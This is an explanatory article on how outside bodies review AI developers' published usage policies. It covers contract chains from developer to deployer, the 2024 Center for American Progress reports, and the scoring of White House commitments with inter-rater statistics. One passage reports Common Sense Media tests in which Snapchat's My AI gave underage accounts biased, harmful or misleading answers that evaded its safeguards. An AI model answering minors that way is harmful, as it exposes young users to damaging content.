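# Public-interest reviews of AI developers' published policies, and how to judge whether their recommendations were adopted

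## What is a public-interest review of an AI developer's policies?

A public-interest review of an AI developer's policies is a published assessment by an outside body with no commercial stake in the result. The reviewer reads the developer's published policies on how people may use its models, compares them with a stated standard, and reports where they fall short. The standard might be the reviewer's own list of recommendations, a set of scored questions, or a pledge the developer has signed. Some reviewers reread the same documents months later.

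The practice exists because AI companies write most of these rules themselves. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a Stanford University study, describes how little the law then required of them. The European Union's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies, and companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House agreed to report appropriate and inappropriate uses. Neither required a company to enforce its policy or prohibit any particular use. China went further, with guidance listing 31 risks that developers had to prohibit. Elsewhere, a developer could publish a strict policy and never enforce it, and it was mostly up to outsiders to notice.

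### The parties

Snap's messaging app, Snapchat, contains a chatbot called My AI. Snap opened it to all users in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), when it ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology. OpenAI is the *developer*, the company that built and trained the model. Snap is the *deployer*, because it put the model into a product, and the person typing is the *end user*. Snap's software sends each message to the model and receives the answer through an *application programming interface*, or API.

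My AI is therefore a *third-party deployment* of OpenAI's model, while ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own website, is a *first-party deployment*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinctions in the glossary of its early 2024 report *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, where it complained that AI documentation mostly ignored the difference between developer and deployer. One company can be both, as Google is when it builds the Gemini models, runs its own chatbot on them and sells access to other businesses.

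Real products don't always fit the definitions neatly. Snap later added Gemini to My AI, according to MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'*, so the chatbot then depended on two developers, each with its own rules. The Center for American Progress had already pointed out that deployers didn't have to tell end users which model was answering them.

### The documents and their force

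A *usage policy*, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, lists what people may not do with a model and what happens if they do it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, prohibit weapons development, real-money gambling and political campaigning, among many other things. Users who violate them may lose access, and they can appeal.

The rules an AI developer publishes on its website bind customers only because customers accept a contract that incorporates them. This contract is the *terms of service*, or for businesses often a "services agreement". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since superseded, incorporated its usage policies by name. An older set of commercial terms from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did the same and added that Anthropic may update the policy. Under such terms, a developer can change what its customers have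 promised by editing a web page, so reviewers have good reason to keep dated copies.

*Developer documentation*, the technical instructions for building on a model, may be binding. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to follow the documentation and to ensure that their end users do too. But an instruction worded with "should" is still only a recommendation, even in a binding document.

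The documentation for *safety tooling* covers the filters, classifiers and monitoring functions that a developer supplies to deployers. Many of these tools are optional. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made safety policies for products that teenagers use, offering them as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). But the main commercial reason to use an optional tool may appear in a different document, and a reviewer who reads only the tool's documentation would miss it. For example, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but the promise lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features.

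A *transparency report* is an account of what a company has done, such as how many violations it found and how many accounts it banned. Some laws require online platforms to publish one. The contents are not promises, however. For example, Snap (2026) states in its terms of service that the information in its Transparency Hub is for informational purposes only. Most social media platforms reported quarterly by early 2024, but the Center for American Progress found no standardized reporting among generative AI developers.

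The *model card*, a summary that a developer publishes alongside a model, has the least force. It lists intended and "out-of-scope" uses, but Klyman notes that it is not an enforceable contract and that licences and terms of service seldom refer to it. For example, the software company Databricks warned in the card for its MPT-30B model against human-facing use without further guardrails. But it released the model under Apache 2.0, a licence with no restrictions on use, so anyone could lawfully ignore the warning.

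Developers also sign custom contracts with cloud companies and large customers, which reviewers normally cannot read. Klyman could not establish how far these contracts alter the public rules. OpenAI reserves the right to grant specific partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows for contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers. The published policy is best read as the default, to which some customers have negotiated exceptions.

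### How a duty passes from developer to end user

Under the standard Services Agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025, the deployer promises not to break OpenAI's policies or permit its end users to break them. The deployer is responsible for everything that end users do through its application. OpenAI can ask the deployer to suspend the account of an end user who violates the agreement, and it can suspend the service if the deployer violates it. The deployer also agrees to bear the cost of outsiders' legal claims related to its application. A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, and a customer of Snap's size may have negotiated its own agreement.

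The deployer then writes its own terms. Snap's terms, effective September 21, 2026, cover My AI by name. Users may not circumvent its safety features, pass its output off as human work, or use the output to train AI models. The OpenAI agreement has a rule similar to the last one, forbidding most uses of output to develop competing models. No public source establishes that Snap wrote its clause for OpenAI's sake. But through Snap's terms, a teenager who has never accepted a contract with OpenAI to use My AI can come under a rule much like OpenAI's.

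Developers differ in how strictly they require deployers to make end users follow their policies. OpenAI's customers must not permit violations, while Anthropic's older terms asked only for "reasonable efforts" to make end users comply, a standard a deployer could meet even if those efforts failed. Anthropic considers the end users of other companies' Claude-based products covered by its policy, but in practice it relies largely on the deployer to enforce it, because the deployer has the contract and the customer's account.

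A developer may not vet the deployer beforehand either. OpenAI used to require businesses to register their applications, but it dropped the requirement in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead, according to the changelog beneath its usage policies. The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but an app does not need approval just because it builds a model into its own features.

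A developer can monitor traffic and cut off API access only when requests pass through its servers. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has to rely on the licence, which Klyman describes as a doubtful remedy. These are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. Even if it does, one legal analysis that Klyman cites holds that a licensee has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and that the developer cannot sue that user either. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably comply anyway, but a prohibition in an open-weight licence is harder to enforce than the same prohibition in an API policy.

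### What the policies contained in 2024

Klyman's study remains a useful picture of the field when reviewers began to take an interest in it. He collected the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. He went through every policy line by line and sorted the uses that any of them prohibited into 127 distinct categories. He then gave each developer a 1 in a category if its policy named the prohibited use in nearly identical words, and a 0 otherwise.

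Of the 30 policies, 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse. Only 21 explicitly named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, which led Klyman to suspect that some developers gave more weight to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. Far fewer policies restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). All nine policies restricting political content came from startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

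The number of prohibited uses differed just as much. Klyman counted 69 in Anthropic's policy, 46 in OpenAI's, 12 in that of the search company Perplexity and 6 in that of the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models. A deployer that offers several developers' models has to deal with policies that prohibit different uses. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 percent of the categories.

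A policy that lists more prohibitions is not necessarily stricter. All 30 policies forbade unlawful content, so a category missing from a policy's list is often still prohibited. Open-weight developers averaged more prohibitions than the rest (24.5 against 20, with a wide spread in both groups), although they are the least able to enforce them. Klyman offers several explanations, including the use of standard licences with long lists attached and the ease of adding a prohibition that nobody expects the developer to enforce. The results also depend on which document is reviewed. Microsoft is not among the 30 and is instead listed as having no usage policy, because of a small model, Phi-2, that it released under a permissive licence. Yet its customers for OpenAI models on the Azure cloud were subject to a code of conduct at the time.

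In an April 2024 post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and that only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. These figures, the best known on enforcement, come from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard, and not from the coding of the 30 policies. By the time of the full study, Klyman could cite the index's next edition, in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed something about enforcement. Some of that increase may be progress, but the group of companies had changed, and disclosing "some high-level details" is a modest standard.

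### Who reviews, and for what

A think tank such as the Center for American Progress wants to prompt action, so its review ends with recommendations to companies, regulators and legislators. University researchers want data that others can check and reuse. Klyman, for example, put his whole table of ones and zeros online. A digital-rights group such as Ranking Digital Rights wants to compare companies publicly against standards of privacy and free expression. Campaign groups tend to start with the people a product might hurt. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, assesses individual products, including My AI, for risks to young people.

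These aims affect what a reviewer notices. Early in 2024, the Center for American Progress dismissed Anthropic's usage policy as "barely one-page". A few months later, Klyman found more prohibited uses in Anthropic's policy than in any other. Anthropic may have revised the text in between, but both assessments could be fair even if it hadn't. The think tank wanted the policy to explain how Anthropic investigates and punishes violations, which a long list of prohibited uses doesn't do.

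### Three questions to keep apart

*What is in the policy?* Someone who reads the current text closely, along with the contract that gives it force, can answer this.

Checking whether a policy has changed takes two dated copies, because a developer's own account of its revisions may leave out the most important ones. OpenAI's changelog entry for January 10, 2024 describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." Klyman cites press reports from that month saying that OpenAI had deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses. A new version may also contain no substantive change. In May 2026 ConductAtlas logged a new version of OpenAI's services agreement that only removed two words and a vertical bar from the header.

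A review may ask whether people follow the policy and whether the developer enforces it, but comparing texts cannot answer either question. Common Sense Media's *My AI* describes tests with accounts that modelled underage users. The chatbot gave them biased, harmful or misleading answers, which were unlikely to trigger its safeguards. Figures from the developer can help, though they usually need explanation. Klyman reports that Google disclosed for the 2024 transparency index that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. This could mean that nobody had broken the rules, that the model had refused every prohibited request, or that Google had made little effort to find violations.

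## What did the Center for American Progress recommend in 2024, and what did it find six months later?

In February 2024 the Center for American Progress recommended changes for AI developers to make. In September it reread the policies of six developers and reported that none had made the changes. How much this finding establishes depends on what the think tank had asked for in February and what it checked in September.

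### The gap between first-party and third-party products

In the February report, Megan Shahi and three colleagues argued that developers took "still minimal" safety measures in their own products and placed "almost nonexistent" safety requirements on deployers.

The gap arises because a developer has much more control over its own product than over anyone else's. Most developers train a model to refuse requests that would violate the usage policy, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs. In its own chatbot, a developer also adds content filters that users cannot change, but a deployer using the same model through the API may add none. Even a good filter misses some violations, because a deployer can break the rules with harmless text, for example by passing a chatbot off as a human.

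Shahi and her colleagues expected most of the use of generative AI, and most of the profit, to come through APIs. They were also thinking of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside company abused Facebook's platform while Facebook did little to monitor it or enforce its terms. They acknowledged that strict control has a drawback too. Apple's practice of approving apps before they enter its App Store has raised serious concerns about competition.

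### The evidence of January 2024

The Center for American Progress worked from public documents, most of which it last accessed in January 2024. It found that the terms of service did not require deployers to use any safety tools, and that outsiders could not tell whether developers followed up. The usage policies did not specify who would investigate a suspected violation, how, or how quickly. OpenAI's January 10 policy mentioned automated systems, human review, user reports and possible penalties such as warnings, but gave no further details. Hundreds of romantic chatbots, which that policy prohibited, appeared in OpenAI's GPT Store within two days of its launch.

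The report's strongest argument is about how users report violations. A deployer that breaks the developer's rules has no incentive to forward a complaint about itself, so the end user needs a way to reach the developer directly. Microsoft offered a contact form. OpenAI had a feedback form, but users could not get to it from the help center, the usage policies or the terms. Inside ChatGPT, they could only mark an answer as good or bad. By late January, users of Anthropic's chatbot could press a button, pick a reason and explain the problem, and the Center for American Progress held this up as the standard for other developers. Anthropic made the change before the report came out, so it counts as part of the baseline rather than as a response to the recommendations.

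Most developers gave deployers only general advice on safety tooling. Microsoft went further, with a code of conduct for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud that required deployers to take safety measures, and a compulsory content filter on the service. The authors still found it unclear how deployers should meet the code's requirements. They also complained that deployers had to piece together safety guidance from dozens of documents.

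A developer needs the relevant prompts and answers to investigate a complaint. Anthropic kept personal data for as long as reasonably necessary, while OpenAI kept API data for 30 days to monitor abuse. Microsoft specified who could see the data, in what circumstances and for how long, which the Center for American Progress considered a higher standard. The Center worried that blanket deletion to protect privacy would leave developers too little time to investigate, but it did not propose a retention period.

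Some of the general claims rest on thin evidence. The authors wrote that all major developers required deployers to disclose that a chatbot was not human, but they cited only Anthropic's policy. Their account of users who could not work out why OpenAI had cut off their access comes from a single forum thread. For Amazon, the endnotes cite its investment in Anthropic and a general page on responsible AI, but no terms of service or usage policy, so readers in September had no February text to use in checking whether Amazon had changed its rules.

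The Center for American Progress discussed Meta separately because the company's Llama 2 model was open-weight. The Center welcomed Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools and tests, but found no details on how Meta would enforce its usage policy. It urged Meta to publish safety principles for open-source use and build better guardrails.

### The recommendations

The report contains 21 recommendations to companies, 11 for the short term and 10 for the medium to long term. The Center for American Progress sorted the short-term ones under four headings.

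Under its first heading, enforcement, the Center for American Progress recommended that developers enforce every policy they have published, keep enough staff to do it, and set up a process for investigating deployers and revoking their API access. This had some precedent. Klyman notes that measures China adopted in July 2023 require providers to act against illegal use by issuing warnings, limiting functions or suspending the service.

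On abuse prevention, the Center for American Progress recommended that content moderation be on by default. A deployer that wanted to turn it off would have to submit a justification. Even if the developer approved the request, it should keep access to the inputs and outputs for a period the industry would agree on.

The recommendations on data and tooling are less specific. Developers and deployers should have suitable ways to share data, with published retention rules, and developers should improve the tools they use to cut off a deployer.

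The Center for American Progress recommended that anyone using a model, in any product, be able to report a violation to both the developer and the deployer. It said the option should be part of the interface, not an email address in a help article. Deployers should be required to include a direct way to report to the developer, and the developer should employ enough people to read the reports. The Center also said users should be able to appeal decisions and have a human review the appeal.

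The Center for American Progress recommended transparency reports only in its medium-to-long-term list. There it asked developers to publish how common violations were, by type of abuse, and to include reports from deployers. It also asked developers to tell users which content had broken the rules, and deployers to name the model behind their product. But the report's introduction called for more transparency about enforcement "immediately", and the press release, *CAP Report Calls for Greater Safeguards for Generative AI*, also lists transparency among the companies' priorities. A developer could therefore reasonably be unsure how soon the think tank expected a transparency report.

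The 21 recommendations do not include better developer documentation for deployers, and none addresses the complaint about scattered guidance. The word "documentation" occurs once in the list, in the item on revoking API access, where it refers to the developer's own record-keeping.

The Center for American Progress also made recommendations to the government, including that the Federal Trade Commission study what safety requirements developers should impose on deployers, and that Congress divide legal liability between developers and deployers.

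### The September re-review

Anastasia Dodd, an intern at the Center for American Progress, and Shahi wrote the follow-up, *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, but omits without explanation Inflection AI, which the February report had counted among the leading developers. The endnotes cite one main policy for each company, such as Anthropic's usage policy or the service terms of Amazon's cloud business. Dodd and Shahi last opened these policies in August 2024 and some of the supporting pages in September.

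Dodd and Shahi concluded that none of the six had "made the changes recommended by CAP". They then named four priorities for immediate action: end-user reporting, content safety tooling, standardized transparency reporting, and documentation that helps deployers comply.

**End-user reporting.** ChatGPT users could report a bad answer to OpenAI, but My AI users could report one only to Snapchat. Microsoft and OpenAI also had feedback forms open to users of third-party products, but those users had to search the companies' websites for them. Google's app store required generative AI apps on Android to include a reporting function, but that function did not necessarily extend to the same product's website. None of Microsoft, OpenAI or the app store required deployers to pass on the complaints they received.

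All six companies had safety tools, and at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave deployers free tools for filtering inputs and outputs, though deployers could leave them off. Dodd and Shahi singled out Microsoft as the only company to review and approve in advance any use of its Azure OpenAI service with "modified abuse monitoring". The application form asked about the customer's organization, size and industry, and listed seven narrow use cases that Microsoft might approve.

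The follow-up describes this as permission to weaken or turn off safety features, but that description combines two systems. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a copy from June 2024, describes them separately. The content filter checks prompts and answers in real time and stops harmful ones. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns of misuse over time. For this monitoring, Microsoft stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and authorized employees could read the ones the system flagged. Customers applied to modify the filter and the monitoring on separate forms, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*.

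When Microsoft let a customer turn monitoring off, it stopped storing that customer's prompts and answers, so no employee could review them. Microsoft intended the exemption for customers with confidential or legally regulated data and a low risk of misuse. That is a sensible reason, but in the February report the think tank wanted developers to keep access to inputs and outputs in exactly this situation. Microsoft therefore followed one abuse-prevention recommendation, by requiring a justification, and did the opposite of the other. The follow-up mentions only the recommendation Microsoft followed. The arrangement probably predates both reports, since the page's change log has no entry after June 2023.

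**Standardized transparency reporting.** Dodd and Shahi wrote that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic published transparency reports that covered what their models could do, but not how many violations the companies detected or received reports of. Of the four documents they cite, Microsoft's is a company-wide report on responsible AI, Google's is a 2023 paper on its cloud business's approach to trust, and Amazon's and Anthropic's describe individual models. OpenAI came closest to the recommendation with a May 2024 report on covert influence operations that had used its products, which covers one kind of violation.

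The authors credit transparency reports with helping to restore public trust in social media companies, but they cite no evidence for this. Shahi was more careful that month in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. In it, Shahi and Conner (2024) called such reports necessary but insufficient.

**Documentation for deployers.** OpenAI and Anthropic had published instructions for adding moderation filters. But developers had not put responsible use and policy compliance into their quick-start guides and FAQs, which a busy deployer is most likely to read. The Center listed 11 separate OpenAI policies and terms to show how scattered the rules were. That example is persuasive for OpenAI, but the claim about quick-start guides covers developers in general, and the endnotes don't cite any of those guides.

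### How the four priorities differ from the original list

A re-review normally measures companies against the recommendations they were given. The four priorities only partly match the February list.

| Priority in September | Counterpart in February | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| End-user reporting | Short-term list, under reporting | Much the same, without appeals or staffing |
| Content safety tooling | Short-term list, under abuse prevention | Still on by default; adds menus in place of free text and limits on the information a model draws on; omits access to inputs and outputs |
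| Standardized transparency reporting | Medium-to-long-term list | Now immediate; adds figures on enforcement actions |
| Documentation for deployers | No recommendation, only a complaint in the text | New |

Enforcement was first on the February list, but by September it was no longer a separate priority and was only partly covered, by the request for figures on enforcement actions. Dodd and Shahi explain why each of the four September priorities is useful and say developers should make other changes too, but they don't explain why they prioritized these four.

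The think tank's change in priorities, though legitimate, makes its verdict less fair to the companies. It had put transparency reports on its medium-to-long-term list, so a developer that had not published one after six months was hardly late. It had also not yet made its recommendation on documentation, so developers could not have adopted it.

### What a reader can check

The follow-up has no scoring table and no rule for deciding when a change counts as adoption. It links to the live policies and gives the month of last access, but provides no archived copies. Neither report mentions a reply from any company, or an attempt to get one.

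The lack of a rule is the most serious of these problems because the verdict could mean either that no developer made *any* of the changes or that no developer made *all* of them. The next sentence of the follow-up points to the second reading, since it says that some developers had requirements in limited areas but that none had the "comprehensive" set. The Center for American Progress' press release, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, doesn't settle which is meant, because it says in one paragraph that developers and deployers had "done little" and in the next that no developer had made the changes.

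The verdict is almost certainly right on the second reading. Even Microsoft, the strictest of the six on tooling, published no count of violations. But on that reading it is a weak claim, because a company that adopted 20 of the 21 recommendations would still fail. The first reading is much more damning, and the evidence doesn't support it. OpenAI's May report, published after the recommendations, supplied a small part of what was recommended, so a cell-by-cell rescoring would at least have to consider it.

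A reader cannot work out a finding for each company from the follow-up. Six developers and four priorities make 24 combinations, and the follow-up names a specific company's practice in 14 of them, if the Google app store's rule counts as Google's. Meta appears only in the statement that all six companies had safety tools, although the February report had made specific requests of it. The only Amazon practice named is the document about its model. The claim that *deployers* had done little rests on a single deployer, Snap.

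Individual facts are easier to check. The OpenAI report on influence operations and Anthropic's model document are fixed publications, and anyone can confirm that Anthropic's document contains no count of violations. But readers cannot confirm from the Center's two reports that a policy stayed the same between January and August, because neither report preserves the policy's text. In February, for example, the authors wrote that users could not reach OpenAI's feedback form from the help center, the usage policies or the terms. In September they cited the same form as a way to report problems directly to OpenAI, though a hard one to find. OpenAI may have made the form easier to reach, or the authors may have described an unchanged form more generously.

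The page behind a live link can change within weeks. In July 2024 Microsoft required every customer of Azure OpenAI to register and declare its intended uses, a much broader form of advance approval than the one in the follow-up. By November, according to Microsoft's *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*, it had dropped general registration and required approval only for changes to the filter or the monitoring. The follow-up doesn't cite this page, but it does cite a neighboring one by live link. A reader who followed that link a few months later could not be sure of seeing what Dodd and Shahi saw.

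Public policies alone could not show whether companies had adopted some of the recommendations. A usage policy does not show whether a company has enough enforcement staff or actually revokes access. For these recommendations, the review could accurately report only that it had found no evidence of a change.

The Center for American Progress listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its 2021 supporters, each in the $100,000 to $499,999 band. Corporate money made up less than 4 percent of its budget that year and, by its own account, did not fund new research. In 2024 it criticized all three companies by name. Microsoft receives the most favorable assessment in both reports, but on points that anyone could check on its website. The center put the corporate share of its contributions below 2.2 percent in 2025. It stopped publishing donors' names early that year, to protect them from the Trump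 administration, so outsiders can no longer check whether companies under review are among them.

### The case for a quick review

Two people with a web browser could produce the follow-up, because it required no special access or cooperation from the companies. The think tank could return to the subject after six months, while the policies were still changing quickly and few others were looking at what developers required of deployers.

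Most of the faults would also have been easy to fix. Klyman worked from public policies too, but readers can check his result for every company. Dodd and Shahi could have added a table of six rows and four columns and saved a copy of each page without needing anything from anyone else.

The Center for American Progress correctly complained that the voluntary commitments seven developers made to the US government in July 2023 did not mention safeguards for third-party use through APIs. In the White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the term "third-party" occurs only in a promise to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, and "APIs" only in a promise of tools for recognizing AI-generated content. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to ones more powerful than any then available, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. A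 company could therefore keep every promise and still sell access to its existing models without requiring any safety features from the deployer.

The recommendations could be useful even if every developer ignored them. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models focused on the companies that first develop them and largely left out deployers. On September 9, 2024, Shahi and Conner asked NIST to add recommendations on third-party safety to each of the draft's seven objectives, where appropriate, and attached the full February report.

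## How is a recommendation turned into criteria that can be scored?

The Center for American Progress reported in September 2024 that no developer had made the changes it recommended, but readers could not tell what would have counted as making them. A reviewer can prevent this by first turning each recommendation into *indicators*, narrow questions that someone can answer from evidence. The most fully documented example for AI companies applies the same steps to promises instead of recommendations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments that the White House began collecting in July 2023.

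### From eight commitments to thirty questions

The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. The three-page text did not specify how much a company had to do to meet each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each one into two to seven yes-or-no questions, 30 in all, and tied every question to a verbatim passage.

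One sentence of the seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

Keeping the original wording protects reviewers from the charge of inventing promises, but it also keeps the original's vagueness. A question such as "does the company protect children?" has no plain yes or no answer, so each indicator also needs a written criterion. For the trust and safety team, the company must name such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to act. For children, the company should work with organizations that combat child sexual abuse material and build tools that reduce the risk of misuse. Paying for outside research is not enough. Most of the judgement goes into these criteria, which the authors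 wrote themselves. The authors observe that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but Meta still earned the point on children through its partnerships because they had decided to credit a constructive step even when the company did something contrary elsewhere.

The authors collected each company's main documents by hand, then used a script to query the AI search service Perplexity about every pairing of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They accepted only material the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the authors independently scored each of the 480 pairings 1 or 0, with a source and a quotation to justify the score. When they disagreed, all four authors discussed the case and settled on a score. They published all 480 final scores with reasons and references.

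Some questions concern a particular model, so the authors chose a flagship for each company. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model of its own, rather than the OpenAI models it sold through Azure, so its score on these questions has little bearing on the service that the Center for American Progress had praised. Google's was Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier in 2024.

Dividing a sentence into questions can also change what it requires. Companies promised either to set up rewards for outsiders who report flaws or to include AI systems in a reward program they already had. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so Adobe and Google, which extended existing programs, received one point out of two even though either option satisfied the commitment. The average score for this commitment was 34.4 percent, the second lowest of the eight commitments.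 If either option were enough to pass, the eight companies with at least one point would all pass and the average would rise to 50 percent.

The word "can" caused a similar problem. The companies promised to join a forum for developing safety standards, and the White House text adds that the forum "can" help members share information on emerging risks. The indicator made this a requirement, and nine companies lost a point over it, though none had promised it. A reviewer should split a sentence at "and" into separate indicators, keep options joined by "or" in one indicator, and not write an indicator for something the text says only "can" happen.

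### The results, and two figures for the same thing

The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). Apple came last with four points (13.3 percent), but it signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while the others had at least 15 months.

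All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. But the criterion requires a sustained effort covering the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI, and the reviewers judged that the fund covered only capabilities. When every company fails a criterion, reviewers should at least suspect that the criterion is flawed.

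The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Membership in the forum was itself enough to earn two of the 30 points, which explains some of the gap. But the gap is about ten of the 30 points, so most of it must have other causes.

In the latest version of their paper, published in the conference proceedings on October 15, 2025, Wang and colleagues report an average for the security of model weights of 17 percent in the abstract and introduction but 22.9 percent in the results section. Their preprint, as revised on September 24, gave 16.7 percent throughout, apart from rounding.

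The detailed scores explain the difference. Sixteen companies were scored on three indicators, for a maximum of 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon one each, for a total of eight, or 16.7 percent. Palantir, a data-analysis company, received all three points by default because, as far as the authors knew, it did not develop frontier models. Including those points, the total is 11, or 22.9 percent.

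So the later figure includes Palantir's default points and the earlier one doesn't. But the conference version is inconsistent about this. Its text still lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, and still says that no company received full marks. Its printed company scores add up to 252 points, but an average of 53.3 percent requires 256. Palantir's three points account for most of the shortfall. The most sensible figure leaves Palantir out, which gives eight points out of 45, or 17.8 percent. Weight security is the worst-scoring commitment whichever figure is used.

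Anyone who quotes the study should say which version they used, because Microsoft's score is 83.3 percent in the text of the September preprint and 73.3 percent in the conference paper. Errors like this are embarrassing, but Wang and colleagues published the score in every cell, so a reader can find and correct them in an afternoon.

### How much did the two scorers agree?

The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases (75.6 percent), which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". But two people answering at random would also agree fairly often, particularly when one answer is much more common than the other. If each said yes to a random 95 percent of the questions, they would agree about 90 percent of the time.

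*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the agreement that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The authors don't report a kappa, and they published final scores instead of each scorer's own. One can still estimate it by assuming that each scorer answered yes in about 53.3 percent of cases, the rate in the final scores.

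- Both say yes by chance: 0.533 × 0.533 = 0.284
- Both say no by chance: 0.467 × 0.467 = 0.218
- Chance agreement: 0.284 + 0.218 = 0.502
- κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The assumption behind this estimate is probably not quite true, but it hardly affects the result, since kappa would be 0.49 if both scorers had said yes 60 percent of the time.

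Whether a kappa of 0.51 is good depends on the scale. Medical researchers use kappa to check whether two doctors read the same scan in the same way, and they have several scales for interpreting it. On the one used in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of shoulder injuries, 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" begins at 0.61. On the stricter scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, 0.51 is weak. The fracture study acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Critics also say that kappa understates agreement as much as the raw percentage overstates it, so *Assessing human–nature connection*, a review of tools for auditing wetlands, reports both. Reviewers of AI policies could easily report both too.

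It is also a little unclear what the 75.6 percent agreement measures. The authors refined their criteria as they scored and discovered disagreements, so the figure may partly reflect unfinished criteria. A better test would be to have two new scorers apply the finished criteria, but the paper reports no such test. Agreement figures for each indicator would also help, because the 117 disagreements are probably concentrated in the vaguest questions, and a reviewer who knew which ones those were could rewrite them.

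The final scores are more reliable than a kappa of 0.51 suggests, because four people discussed every disputed case. But when one company leads another by only a point or two, the lead may result from how a discussion went. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to explain this way, but the three-point gap between Anthropic and Google could be, since it amounts to a single indicator.

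### Questions that do not apply

The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had by far the highest average score, 92.2 percent. Half of the companies (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) received all four points by default, because their flagship models produced only text or, in Palantir's case, because its product generated no sound or images.

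Wang and colleagues report an average of 83.9 percent for the eight companies that make audio or visual models. These companies earned 27 of 32 points, which is 84.4 percent. The published figure matches 26 of 31 points, so the authors probably also removed a point that Amazon had received for audio marking, because its Nova models don't generate audio. Marking is still the best-scoring commitment after the correction, and six of the eight companies still have full scores.

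Default points have a larger effect on individual companies' scores. Apple makes image models and had announced that it would label their output, but it had not shown that it did, and it received no points. Scale AI, which had nothing to label, received four points by default. Those four are more than a third of its total, and without them its score drops from 37 percent to 27 percent of the questions that apply to it. Seven of the 14 points in Palantir's detailed table are defaults. Across all companies, removing the default points leaves about 220 points out of 444, slightly under half.

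Reviewers can remedy this by adding a third answer, "not applicable", which removes the question from the company's total. They then have to publish how many questions remained for each company, because a percentage of 23 questions is not quite comparable to a percentage of 30.

The remedy works less well, however, when a question fails to apply only because of a choice the company made. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot cut off a deployer's API access, but it would be odd to excuse it from every question about stopping misuse on that ground. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) faced this problem. In the review, which was led from the University of Cambridge, 15 researchers compared the safety policies of six companies with 42 practices that the UK government had published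 on October 27 of that year. Meta, which released its model weights, came last with 48 percent. It lost most of its points on securing weights and preventing misuse, so the reviewers evidently did not excuse it from those questions because it released its weights.

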